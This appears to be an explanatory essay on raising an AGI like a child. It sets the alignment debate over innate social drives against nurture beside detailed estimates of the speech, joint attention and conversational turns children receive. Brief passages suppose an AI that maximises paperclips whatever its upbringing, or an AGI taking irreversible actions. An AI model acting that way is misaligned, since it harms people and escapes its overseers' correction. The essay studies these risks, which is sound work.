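# How much caregiver interaction a human childhood contains, and whether AI developers could supply it

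## The proposal to raise an AI like a child, and what it would have to supply

Some researchers have proposed that developers raise an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can) roughly as parents raise a child. People would talk to the system over a long period, attend to what it does, answer it and correct it. It would get some of its values from this upbringing, and not only from written rules or large amounts of text. Such a system is an artificial learner, an AI system whose abilities or dispositions still depend on future training or experience.

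Raising an AI like a child is appealing because childhood is the only process known to produce general intelligences that mostly get along with people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, caregivers pass on the goals and values of earlier generations and shelter children who are trying out new ones. But a childhood takes a great deal of other people's time, which a developer would have to supply.

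### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising an AI like a child is about as old as computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation, and towards the end he considered how to build one. Writing the whole program by hand looked slow. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to fill the storage (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion), or 3,000 person-years, assuming they discarded none of their work.

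To get around this, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He observed that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that the mind at birth is like a blank notebook, with so little mechanism that programmers could write something similar. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child, but he did not estimate how much work that is.

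He also expected the early attempts to fail. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and teach the next. Each attempt therefore requires a full education, or somewhat less if the experimenter can tell early that the machine won't learn well.

Turing was not very concerned that the machine might lack legs or eyes. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed without the usual senses as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Turing was much more concerned about teaching by reward and punishment alone, because a pupil with no other channel gets at most one bit of information, a yes or no, from each reward or punishment. Picking out one word from a thousand equally likely candidates takes about ten such signals (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so a ten-word sentence takes about a hundred. A child who had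 to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, meaning language, through which a teacher can tell the pupil things directly.

Turing's remarks on homework, chess and learning English all concerned ability. He did not discuss whether the grown machine would treat people well.

### Social drives first, family second

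The safety version of the proposal came much later. Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, considered "neuromorphic" AGI, whose designers imitate the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that it is reasonable to reason about such a system from how humans behave. They suggested that the system may need basic drives towards social interaction to develop its abilities at all, and that developers could build on these drives to make it friendly to people. Designers would first find out how human social instincts work and install something like them, before the system grows up in something like a loving family. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* contains a related scheme for robots with bodies and brain-like hardware, in which a developmental process introduces different prosocial computations over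 time.

"Drive" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of a hypothetical AGI built on the brain's own algorithms. His *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns from reward which actions to repeat. The innate drives are its reward function, which determines what counts as reward: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good. A social drive would be another part of that function, such as one that makes other people's approval pleasant. Parenting works with this innate drive but cannot create it.

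Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point central to an early argument against the proposal, in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a television plot in which the heroes board an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry the control lever off its bridge and fit it to their own ship, which then gains the same power. Yudkowsky compares kind parents to the lever. He argues that people notice parents' kindness because it varies between families, and overlook the machinery inside the child because nearly every child has it.

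He backed this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also sense the cold and link that signal to fur growth. By the same reasoning, a mind that becomes kind *if* people treat it kindly is harder to build than one that is kind regardless. A developer who cannot build the simpler design should not count on building the more complicated one. A machine that only maximises the number of paperclips would continue to do so even if it were raised by loving parents.

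Byrnes agrees, and points to people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees at home from birth, with plenty of affection and firm boundaries, and have sometimes lost limbs as a result. He thinks an AGI would develop prosocial goals and values if it had suitable innate social instincts and suitable life experience to act on them, but that the experience would not work without the instincts.

Scott Viteri argues for the opposite emphasis. He holds that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the chips, the network design and the learning rule). His main reason is that systems differ less as they become more capable. The most capable systems share much the same architecture, and accurate networks tend to form the same internal concepts, such as detectors for curves in images. Values are built from concepts, so he expects the pressures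 that make concepts converge to act on values too. He does not find this very comforting, because he also expects machines to become clever before they become wise.

Byrnes replied that Viteri had not specified what kind of AI would be raised. A chess program on wheels, placed in a family home, could roam until it found a board, play itself for ten years, and learn only chess. A system that only predicts the next word would do no better as a child. When the mother began "How are", it would finish her sentence for her. It would say "I'm hungry" when people usually say it, regardless of its own state.

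Viteri conceded that programmers must supply the loop through which the system acts on its surroundings and takes in the results, though he thinks they need to specify only a little. Yudkowsky granted to a commenter that a grown AI would depend on its environment in whatever way its designers had arranged. Both therefore accept that the effect of an upbringing depends on how the machine is built. They disagree about how much must be built in beforehand, and no experiment has settled that.

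Language models have complicated the question. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing a sullen teenager's emotional responses line by line, but today's systems acquire a good deal of human-like behaviour without anyone writing it, and Viteri relies on this fact. Byrnes answers that such behaviour comes from imitating an enormous quantity of human text, which no child does, so it is poor evidence about upbringings. That seems right, but a learner that has already absorbed much of human culture from text might still need far less from its caregivers than a newborn does, or might need something different from them.

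Seth Herd, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has since grown more doubtful about the proposal. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its optimistic conclusions, which he says he only half endorsed at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. In the discussion below that post, he calls the framing inadequate for aligning even a fairly human-like AGI. He argues that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the system probably will not have them, and that humans who do have them behave well within a particular kind of society, which would not surround an AGI in the same way.

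### What a sufficient upbringing would leave open

If nothing in a learner responds to care, a million hours of it will have no more effect than one hour. Estimating the amount of care is therefore worthwhile only on the assumption that upbringing partly shapes how a learner develops.

More caregiver interaction would not necessarily produce a better result. Byrnes reads the twin and adoption studies as evidence that ordinary differences between parents have little effect on adult personality, except in cases of flagrant abuse or neglect. If something similar held for machines, a developer would have to provide some minimum of care but would gain little by imitating the most attentive parents. Byrnes also suspects that the effects of a childhood fade in any system that keeps learning, much as grown children who move away drop habits their parents worked hard to instil. He still thinks the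 childhood deserves attention, partly because an AGI might take irreversible steps before the effects faded.

He also doubts that a loving family is the practical way to supply the experience. Conversation happens at human speed, which might slow down a much faster learner, and he suspects that most social learning comes from watching people anyway.

Even a complete upbringing would not show that the resulting AI was safe. Many people with attentive parents have gone on to do serious harm. Herd adds that the innate mechanisms behind prosocial behaviour are weak or absent in the 5–10% of the population considered sociopathic or psychopathic, and that every AI system so far lacks them or has them only weakly. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about AGI's safety should draw much more on the one general intelligence that exists, that of animals and especially humans. But no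 known human upbringing guarantees safety, and the human record may not even provide a fair base rate for AGI. As Byrnes points out, that record carries over directly only to something that falls within the human range in every respect, which an AGI would not.

If a developer could supply as much caregiver interaction as a child gets, that would remove one practical objection to the proposal, but it would not address the objections about drives.

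### What there is to count

Developers now build language models mainly by pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text in a huge body of writing. They then adjust the model with far smaller sets of example answers, ratings and automatically scored tasks, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably.

Almost none of the pretraining text addresses the model or responds to anything it has just done, whereas caregivers do both with a child. Caregiver interaction covers everything a person looking after a child does with or towards that child, including talking, replying, sharing attention, holding and correcting. The following example shows the parts that researchers count.

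A two-year-old in a kitchen points at the kettle and makes a noise. Her father looks where she is pointing and says at once, "Kettle. It's hot." His words are child-directed speech because he addresses them to her. They are also a contingent reply, which is a prompt response to what the child has just done or said. Her noise and his answer together make a conversational turn, in which adult and child vocalise one after the other within a few seconds. While both attend to the kettle, they are in joint attention, although stricter definitions also require each to know that the other is attending. Then the father spends five minutes on the phone discussing the car with his sister. His side of the call is overheard speech, because the child can hear it but he addresses it to someone else.

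The phone call might contain several hundred words and no turns with the child. The remark about the kettle has three words, one turn and a couple of seconds of a grown man's full attention. An estimate that counted only words would rate the call as by far the richer experience, and an estimate that counted only turns would give it nothing. For that reason the interaction budget, the total that an upbringing contains or that a developer would have to provide, needs three separate figures:

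- words, with child-directed and overheard speech kept apart;
- hours of a caregiver's attention;
- exchanges, meaning turns and contingent replies.

The first figure is the easiest for a machine to match, since text and recordings cost little to reproduce. A developer would pay people for the hours, unless a teacher model (an AI system that scores, corrects or answers another one during training) took over some of the work. Exchanges fall between the two in difficulty. A machine can reply within a second, but we would need evidence to know whether its reply does for the learner what the father's did.

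A developer that raises a single artificial learner needs one full budget for each attempt, as Turing's remarks about failed pupils imply. The developer might also make copies of a trained system by duplicating its stored parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy can run, and perhaps go on learning, separately from the original. If the copies stay unchanged, a single upbringing serves them all. The budget multiplies with the number of copies if each one keeps learning from its own experience and needs its own people to talk to.

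## Measuring how much speech a child hears

Researchers can estimate how many words a child hears by recording her for a day, counting what people say to her, and multiplying by the number of days. A whole day takes too long to transcribe, so they listen to part of it and scale up, and the result depends heavily on which part they choose. Two careful studies of North American children estimated 3.5 and 11.4 minutes of child-directed speech per hour. Most of that difference probably comes from when and how the researchers listened, and it carries through to any total for a childhood.

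### Hourly visits and the 30 million words

The best-known estimate, which predates daylong recording, comes from *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995). Betty Hart and Todd Risley followed 42 families in Kansas. An observer visited each home for about an hour a month until the child turned three, and recorded what the parents said to the child. Children of professional parents heard an average of 2,153 words an hour, working-class children heard 1,251, and children in the six families on welfare heard 616.

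Hart and Risley then scaled these rates up. They assumed that a young child is awake for 100 hours a week, which is a little over 14 hours a day and 5,200 hours a year. Over four years that makes 20,800 hours, so the totals are:

- professional families: 2,153 × 20,800 ≈ 45 million words;
- working-class families: 1,251 × 20,800 ≈ 26 million words;
- families on welfare: 616 × 20,800 ≈ 13 million words.

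The difference between the top and the bottom, about 32 million words, became famous as the "30 million word gap".

This calculation treats the observed hour as a typical waking hour, which it probably wasn't. An observer recording a parent and child has to visit when both are at home and the child is awake, and wouldn't schedule a visit for an hour when the parent is driving or the child is playing alone. People may also talk more when someone is watching. Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues note in *What Do North American Babies Hear?* that short, structured sessions with a mother and child seem to overestimate how much speech children get, and that a camera or an observer can change how much people talk even in natural settings.

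If the visits inflated every family's rate by the same factor, they inflated the gap by that factor too. If the true rates were half the recorded ones, the gap would be 16 million words. The error would be larger if professional parents performed more for the observer than other parents did. The totals also include a fourth year of life, which Hart and Risley did not observe.

### Recording a whole day

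A daylong recording can be made without an observer present. The child wears a small audio recorder, usually in the chest pocket of a special shirt or vest, while the family goes about its day. Many researchers use LENA, a commercial system that combines a recorder with analysis software. In Bergelson and colleagues' North American study, 61 children aged 3 to 20 months each contributed one recording, and the recordings averaged 13.25 hours.

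Transcribing recordings by hand is slow. On Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, a researcher and local speakers of Yélî Dnye, the island's language, needed 60 to 70 minutes to transcribe, annotate and loosely translate one minute of sound. At that pace, a 13-hour day of recording would take about 850 hours, roughly five months of full-time work. Researchers therefore transcribe only a sample and either process the rest with software or leave it unanalysed.

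The most useful comparison here is *Cross linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, by Bunce and colleagues. They pooled one daylong recording from each of 69 children under about three who were growing up with North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal (a Mayan language of southern Mexico) or Yélî Dnye. For the English and Spanish recordings, a script picked 15 two-minute clips at random from each child's day. The Tseltal sample used nine 5-minute clips per child, and the Yélî Dnye sample used nine 2.5-minute clips. Annotators transcribed every audible human voice in the clips and marked who was talking to whom.

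Each child's figure comes from between 22.5 and 45 minutes of audio. Sampling errors should largely cancel in the average over many children, but a single child's figure could be far off. At least one North American child heard no directed speech in the sampled half hour, but people may have talked to that child at other times.

Annotators also have to decide whom a speaker is addressing, and researchers have used two rules for this. Bunce and colleagues tried to identify the intended listener, and counted speech as directed only if it was addressed exclusively to the recorded child. The North American study by Bergelson and colleagues instead classified speech by whether it sounded like the high, sing-song voice that many adults use with small children. A mother's cooing at the dog counts as child-directed under the second rule but not the first. A father's flat-voiced order to his toddler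 to get off the table may count under the first rule but not the second. If he calls both of his children to dinner at once, the first rule excludes the call from the recorded child's total.

Judging by sound whether speech is addressed to a child also depends on knowing the community. In *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages*, untrained Canadian English speakers could pick out speech to children in Farsi recordings from a city, but only trained raters could do so in recordings from a rural Tseltal community.

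Even trained annotators disagree fairly often. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In Bunce and colleagues' data, kappa for the addressee ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across the collections of recordings. These values are fairly low, but most of the disagreements were about whether a voice was present or whether two people were talking at once. Annotators seldom confused one kind of addressee with another. Video helps annotators agree. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, used it to see where speakers were looking and reached a kappa of 0.89.

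### How often the software errs

LENA's software cuts a recording into short stretches and gives each a label, such as a nearby woman, a nearby man or the child wearing the recorder. It estimates the number of adult words from the sound, without recognising the words. This method can process thousands of days of recordings, but it makes many mistakes.

Bergelson and colleagues had three people listen to each of 12,684 clips that LENA had labelled as nearby adult speech. In 1,798 of them, or 14%, most of the listeners heard something other than speech, or speech too unclear to classify. The majority disagreed with LENA's label of male or female 22% of the time. Some errors were systematic. LENA mislabelled men as women more often when the men were using a child-directed voice. The study could not measure how much adult speech LENA had missed, because the listeners only heard clips that LENA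 had labelled as adult speech.

*Everyday language input and production in 1001 children from 6 continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) found that automatic and manual measurements agreed reasonably well, with a median score of 0.74 where 1 would be perfect. But it also reports that automatic tools still could not separate child-directed from overheard speech accurately enough to use, which is a more serious limitation for an interaction budget. An automatic word count therefore includes both remarks made to the child and phone calls the child overhears. Any figure for directed speech alone still depends on people listening to clips.

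### Busy stretches and random clips

The higher of the two rates, 11.36 minutes of child-directed speech an hour, comes from the North American study by Bergelson and colleagues. The researchers took 20 "conversational blocks" from each recording rather than sampling the day at random. A block was a stretch in which LENA had detected people vocalising with pauses of less than five seconds, and it had to contain at least ten clips of nearby adult speech. This excluded quiet periods, and the researchers state that the method cannot measure how much speech occurs over a whole day. It works well for their purpose, which was to compare men with women and younger children with older ones.

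When Bunce and colleagues sampled at random, the North American children heard 3.49 minutes of speech directed to them per hour. Five of the recordings were in both studies.

Data from Rossel Island show how much the choice of clips alone can affect the result. Researchers there took both kinds of sample from the same ten children on the same days, with the same annotators. The children heard 3.13 minutes of directed speech an hour in the random clips and 14.45, or 4.6 times as much, in one-minute clips chosen for their lively turn-taking. The two North American figures differ by a factor of 3.3, so a difference in sampling could easily account for the gap.

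Denser talk in the conversational blocks probably isn't the whole explanation. If the blocks differed from the rest of the day only in density, they should also contain more speech between adults. They contained slightly less, at 7.3 minutes an hour compared with 8.06 in the random clips. The coding rules may explain this. A study that classifies speech by tone of voice will count speech to siblings and pets as speech to the child, whereas Bunce and colleagues excluded it. The blocks also counted only adults near the recorder, while the random clips included anyone audible, such as two people talking across the room.

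Published research has nevertheless treated the higher figure as if it were a daily average. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites an estimate of 3.63 directed minutes an hour for Tseltal children and describes it as at least three times less than comparable estimates from the United States and Canada. But the Tseltal figure came from random clips, while the 11.36 figure came from conversational blocks. When both groups are measured using random clips and the same coding rules, the figures are nearly the same, at 3.54 for Tseltal and 3.49 for North American English.

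### Directed and overheard speech across societies

The table gives the rates from random or mostly random samples, with overheard speech beside them. The last row comes from Schick and Stoll, who recorded 12 children aged 12 to 57 months in two Shipibo-Konibo villages in the Peruvian Amazon. They transcribed an hour from each recording day, 53 hours in all.

| Community | Directed minutes per hour | Overheard minutes per hour | Source |
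|---|---|---|---|
| North American English | 3.49 | 8.06 | Bunce and colleagues |
| British English | 3.69 | 4.38 | Bunce and colleagues |
| Argentinian Spanish | 4.77 | 10.83 | Bunce and colleagues |
| Tseltal, Mexico | 3.54 | 11.08 | Bunce and colleagues |
| Yélî Dnye, Papua New Guinea | 3.13 | 19.87 | Bunce and colleagues |
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 | Schick and Stoll |

The rates of child-directed speech are close together. Rossel Islanders talk to babies face to face and treat them as conversation partners, while Tseltal adults traditionally expect small children to watch what goes on around them. Yet children in both places hear between three and four minutes of speech directed at them per hour. Overheard speech varies much more. Children on Rossel Island, where people speak Yélî Dnye, hear more than four times as much of it as British children.

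The figures for overheard speech are less reliable than those in the other column because studies define overheard speech differently. Bunce and colleagues count only speech to adults. Earlier analyses of the same Tseltal and Yélî Dnye annotations counted all speech to anyone except the recorded child, including speech to other children and mixed groups. Those analyses found 21 minutes an hour for Tseltal and 35.9 for Yélî Dnye, nearly double the figures in the table. Schick and Stoll's figure of 16.3 minutes is also based on the broader definition. In all these figures, each speaker's time is counted separately, so two people talking at once for a minute count as two minutes.

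In Bunce and colleagues' statistical model, Yélî Dnye children heard significantly less directed speech than North American children when the number of people talking was held constant. Without that adjustment, the difference disappeared. The Yélî Dnye children had an average of about six other talkers around them, compared with fewer than two for the North American children, so they heard about as much directed speech in total even though each person said less to them. The unadjusted figure is the right one for estimating how much interaction a child receives. The adjusted figure matters to a developer who wants to know how the work might divide among several people.

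Some of this speech comes from other children. In the Shipibo-Konibo villages, where older children look after younger ones, other children supplied 1.8 of the 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour, or 46%. On Rossel Island they supplied about a quarter. In North America nearly all directed speech came from adults, mostly women. Counting only adult speech would lower the Shipibo-Konibo figure to 2.1 minutes an hour.

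Some communities may lie well outside the range in the table. Estimates for the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian lowlands, go as low as half a minute an hour, although another set ranges from 3.1 to 7.8 minutes depending on which speech the researchers counted. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites a comparison in which toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan community heard 55 directed utterances an hour and toddlers in Chicago heard 605. Differences in how researchers sampled the day can't explain this eleven-fold gap as easily as they explain the Tseltal comparison. A camera or observer might have affected the two groups differently, but the difference in effect would have to be very large to explain the gap.

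A systematic review by Alejandrina Cristia (2023) also found consistently higher rates of directed speech in urban societies than in rural ones. Bunce and colleagues found no clear urban-rural divide, but they had only about ten children from each community outside North America and caution that such small samples could miss real differences. Cristia's review covers many more studies, but their methods varied widely, a problem Bunce and colleagues set out to avoid. It seems safest to treat three to five minutes an hour as typical of the communities sampled in comparable ways, and to leave open how much lower the rate is elsewhere.

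### What remains of the word gap

The dispute over Hart and Risley's gap became heated in 2019. In *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, Douglas Sperry, Linda Sperry and Peggy Miller studied children in five American communities and counted speech from everyone around them, including speech the children only overheard. They did not reproduce the gap, and they found large differences between communities of the same social class. Roberta Golinkoff, Erika Hoff and colleagues replied in *Language Matters* that the new sample had no professional families to compare with the poor ones, and that overheard speech is no substitute for speech addressed to the child. Both objections have some force, and the second means that the dispute is partly about which speech to count.

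Later evidence suggests that the answer depends on what one counts. The study of 1,001 children pooled more than 2,500 daylong recordings, nearly 41,000 hours, from children aged 2 to 48 months in 12 countries. Bergelson and colleagues used the mother's education as a proxy for social class and found that it did not predict how much adults talked near the child, either in the full sample or among the 206 North American children alone. But they counted all clear adult speech near the recorder, whether directed at the child or overheard, so their result cannot rule out a gap in directed speech.

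Two meta-analyses combined the results of many earlier studies of social class and the speech children hear. For LENA's measure of adult talk, the correlation with social class was 0.19, or 0.12 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. For studies with human annotators, it was 0.09 for all speech and 0.34 for infant-directed speech. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation between families (0.34² ≈ 0.12), and one of 0.09 for less than 1%. Most of the human-annotated studies used short laboratory recordings, so part of the 0.34 correlation may reflect differences in how parents behave when they know a researcher is listening.

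The earlier North American study allows a rough estimate in words. Children in it heard about 1.3 more minutes of child-directed speech an hour for each step in the mother's education, from no degree to a bachelor's degree to an advanced degree. Two steps add about 2.7 minutes, or about 400 words an hour at an assumed 150 words per minute of talking. Over Hart and Risley's 20,800 hours, that is 8.4 million words. This is still too high for a whole childhood because the rate comes from the conversational blocks. If the blocks inflate the difference as much as they seem to inflate the average, the gap is between 2 and 3 million words.

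The two samples differ, because mothers without a degree are not equivalent to families on welfare. Richer American families probably do direct more speech to their children than poorer ones, but 30 million words is very likely a large overestimate of the gap. The amount of speech also varies widely within each social class, so a developer looking for a "normal" amount would find a wide range in any one group.

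### Three years in hours and words

At 12 hours a day, three years contain 12 × 365 × 3 = 13,140 hours. Over that time, a child would hear about 790 hours of directed speech at 3.6 minutes per hour, or about 2,400 hours at 11 minutes per hour.

The upper total should not be used for an average child, because it is calculated as if every waking hour resembled the conversational blocks. The 69 children in Bunce and colleagues' sample averaged 3.66 minutes per hour, which is 44 minutes a day, or about 800 hours over the three years. The highest rate for any one child was 10.12 minutes per hour, which would give about 2,200 hours if it continued for all three years, but that rate comes from half an hour of sound and is likely to be partly chance.

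Using one rate for all three years is a reasonable simplification. Bunce and colleagues and the study of conversational blocks both found no evidence that directed speech changed with age, though overheard speech seemed to fall as children got older. The Rossel Island data, taken alone, showed a small rise in directed speech, but they covered only ten children.

The 12 hours should include naps, because the rate is an average over the whole recorded day, asleep or awake. The random clips did not exclude naps, partly because some of the communities have no set naptime. If a child naps for two of the 12 hours and nobody talks to her then, her 44 minutes fall within ten waking hours, or 4.4 minutes per waking hour. Applying that rate to 12 waking hours would give about 960 hours over three years, 20% more than 44 minutes a day gives.

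Converting hours of speech into a word count requires a speaking rate. Adults in ordinary English conversation say roughly 150 words per minute while talking. Speech to infants is usually slower, with longer pauses, so 100 words per minute is a plausible lower value. Both rates are round-number assumptions, and the word count changes in proportion to the rate used.

| Directed minutes per hour | Where the rate comes from | Hours in three years | Words at 100 a minute | Words at 150 a minute |
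|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lowest Tsimane' estimate | 110 | 0.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 3.13 | Yélî Dnye, random clips | 685 | 4.1 million | 6.2 million |
| 3.66 | Average of 69 children, random clips | 800 | 4.8 million | 7.2 million |
| 4.77 | Argentinian Spanish, random clips | 1,045 | 6.3 million | 9.4 million |
| 11 | North American conversational blocks | 2,410 | 14.5 million | 21.7 million |

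Estimates of directed speech range from about 37 hours a year (the lowest figure for the Tsimane') to about 800 (at the conversational-block rate). The average for the 69 children is about 270 hours a year.

Hart and Risley's rates give much higher totals over the same 13,140 hours: about 8 million words for the families on welfare, 16 million for the working-class families and 28 million for the professional ones. Even the lowest of these is above the average from the random clips. At 150 words a minute, their working-class rate of 1,251 words an hour is 8.3 minutes of talking an hour, much closer to the rate in conversational blocks than in random clips. This could be because observers tended to visit during livelier hours of the day, or because their visits made families talk more.

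Overheard speech adds more than directed speech does. The 69 children heard other people talking with adults for an average of 10.08 minutes an hour. Over three years that is about 2,200 hours, or 13 to 20 million words. Directed and overheard speech together come to 18 to 27 million words. On Rossel Island, under the broader definition of overheard speech, the overheard part alone would be 47 to 71 million words if the islanders speak at the same rate as English speakers and their words carry about as much information.

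Automatic counts offer a partial check, because they cover directed and overheard speech together. In *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, Jill Gilkerson, Jeffrey Richards and colleagues (2017) used LENA on more than 3,000 recordings of American children and found a typical count of roughly 12,000 adult words in a 12-hour day, or about 13 million over three years. In the random clips, North American children heard 11.55 minutes an hour of both kinds of speech, which comes to 15 to 23 million words over the same period.

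The automatic count is lower, by somewhere between a seventh and two fifths. This is probably mostly because LENA counts only adults who are near the child and clearly audible, whereas human annotators include distant voices, overlapping voices and other children. The study of 1,001 children is consistent with this. LENA detected roughly 200 adult vocalisations an hour in that study, and the adult clips that listeners verified in the earlier North American study lasted about a second and a half each (4.13 hours ÷ 9,599 clips). At that length, 200 vocalisations make about five minutes of clear, nearby adult speech an hour, less than half of what the annotators heard in the random clips. LENA also makes errors that raise its count, such as labelling noise as speech, but these do not seem large enough to close the gap.

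In her first three years, a typical child hears about 800 hours of directed speech, containing something like 5 to 7 million words. Few of the recorded children were older than four, so the recordings are of little use for estimating later years. A six-year-old spends much of the day at school or with friends, so the rate of 3.66 minutes an hour may no longer hold.

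## Measuring attention, turn-taking and care

Audio recorders capture what a caregiver says but miss other parts of care, such as a father looking where his daughter points or carrying her for ten minutes. Researchers measure these by filming children, following them and taking notes, or questioning their parents. These methods cover much less of childhood than audio recordings do, and most of the data come from the first three years.

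### Joint attention in the playroom

Researchers usually measure joint attention by filming a parent and child at play and going through the film afterwards. For *Who Leads and Who Follows?*, Perapoch Amadó, Phillips and colleagues (2025) sat 48 mothers and infants at a table with three toys. Half of the infants were about 5 months old and half about 15 months. Coders stepped through the film, which had 50 frames per second, and noted whether each person was looking at a toy, at the other person or elsewhere. A session with a 15-month-old lasted six and a half minutes on average, or about 19,000 frames per person. Two coders of the same film agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64.

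Eye trackers make it easier to tell what a child is looking at than a head camera alone, which shows only what is in front of the child's face. Parent and child each wear a light headset with one camera facing outwards and another aimed at the eye, and software calculates which part of the scene the eye is pointing at. *Implementing mobile eye tracking in psychological research* describes joint attention as the time when both people look at the same object. Using eye trackers, Yu and Smith (2013) found in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* that one-year-olds and their parents could come to look at the same toy by watching each other's hands, without following each other's eyes.

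Infants at play seldom look at a parent's face, so measurements of joint attention depend heavily on whether the definition requires some sign that each person knows the other is attending. Roemer (2018) separates "coordinated" joint engagement, which involves eye contact, from "supported" joint engagement, which doesn't. *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention* (Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen, 2026) counted joint attention only when parent and child focused on the same thing for at least three seconds and one of them acknowledged it with a look, a gesture or a word.

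Under that rule, joint attention filled 76% of the play session by the age of three. The same paper cites much lower shares from earlier work on younger children:

- about 2% at 6 and 9 months, in a study by Roger Bakeman and Lauren Adamson;
- 17–18% at 14 months, in rural and urban Mozambique;
- 26% between 14 and 31 months, among eight children in a Nigerian village.

Joint attention increases with age. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues saw it rise steadily in the 14 Swedish children they filmed from 9 months onwards, and Perapoch Amadó and colleagues found longer and more frequent spells at 15 months than at 5. But the list above is not a growth curve, because it mixes countries, settings and coding rules.

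The rules for when a spell of joint attention starts and ends could greatly change how much of it a study records. A review of research on deaf and hard-of-hearing infants, *Assessing Parent Behaviours in Parent–Child Interactions*, found that some researchers count a spell as started after three seconds of mutual focus and others after five. The spell ends when one partner has stopped responding for a set time, which ranges from 3 to 15 seconds. In *Brain-Behavior Associations During Interactions Between Caregivers and Infants*, the average spell lasted 18.5 seconds. If a child looks away for ten seconds between two spells of that length, a researcher using the 3-second limit records two spells totalling 37 seconds, while one using the 15-second limit could record a single spell of 47 seconds.

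### From a playroom to a waking day

No parent spends 10.6 hours a day in joint attention with a three-year-old, which is what 76% of a 14-hour waking day would be. The researchers had asked the Swedish parents to play with their children in a small room with toys, for sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues point out that shutting a parent and child in a room with toys makes them more likely to attend to the same objects. At home, the parent also has to cook and answer the door, and siblings and television can distract the child.

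More artificial tests are an even worse guide. In many experiments on joint attention, an adult turns to look at something on a fixed schedule and the researcher checks whether the infant follows. In *Joint Attention in Infancy*, Suarez Rivera (2019) gave nine-month-olds such a test and also watched them play freely with a parent. She found that the two methods did not measure the same underlying process.

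Schatz, Suarez-Rivera and colleagues (2022), in *Joint engagement in the home environment is frequent, multimodal, timely, and structured*, recorded 38 mothers at home for two hours each with their infants, who were 13 to 23 months old. Mothers joined in within seconds of an infant handling an object, much as they do in laboratories, and did so more when they were close by. Episodes of joint attention in laboratories are therefore probably similar to those at home. But laboratory sessions can't show how many episodes happen in a day, because that depends on how long a caregiver is nearby and free.

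Nobody seems to have published the share of a child's whole waking day that joint attention fills. An audio recorder can't detect gaze, and few families would put up with cameras for 14 hours. Applying the playroom shares only to the hours when someone is actively looking after the child gives a rough estimate. If that is two to four hours a day, and joint attention fills between a quarter and three quarters of it, the child gets between half an hour and three hours of joint attention a day. This is a guess, but a better one than 10.6 hours.

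### Turns, and telephone calls that look like turns

Conversational turns are easier to count over a whole day because a recorder can pick them up. LENA's software looks for places where its labels alternate between adult and child. According to *When Do Caregivers Talk?* (Soderstrom and Wittebolle, 2013), it counts a turn when an adult and the child vocalise within five seconds of each other. In the American recordings that Gilkerson and colleagues analysed, a child under four typically had between 400 and 500 turns in a 12-hour day, or about 38 an hour.

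The software doesn't detect whom an adult is talking to. Suppose a mother spends ten minutes on the telephone next to a baby who babbles five times a minute. She often pauses to listen, but rarely for as long as five seconds. LENA discards overlapping sounds, so perhaps half of the 50 babbles are lost because she is talking over them. The other 25 fall in her pauses, and she starts speaking again soon after each one. The software can therefore record 25 turns, as many as it would normally record in 40 minutes, even though she never answered the baby.

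Naja Ferjan Ramírez, Daniel Hippe and Patricia Kuhl compared the software with human coders in *Comparing Automatic and Manual Measures of Parent–Infant Conversational Turns* (2021), using recordings of 70 infants at five ages between 6 and 24 months. LENA's count was higher than the coders' at every age, and the gap was largest for the youngest infants. This would be expected if accidental adjacency is a large part of the problem, since young babies babble without much regard to who is speaking.

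The count also misses exchanges in which a child points and gets an answer, because the software detects only the answer. It excludes turns with other children too, which matters in places like the Shipibo-Konibo villages, where other children supply nearly half of the speech directed at a child.

Published studies don't all count turns the same way. *When Do Caregivers Talk?* counts a change of speaker in either direction, whereas *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* counts only an adult utterance followed by an infant's. If a mother and baby produce four alternating utterances, starting with the mother, the first definition gives three turns and the second gives two. Descriptions of LENA's word count also vary. *The education word gap emerges by 18months* describes it as the number of words spoken to the child, although the count includes overheard speech.

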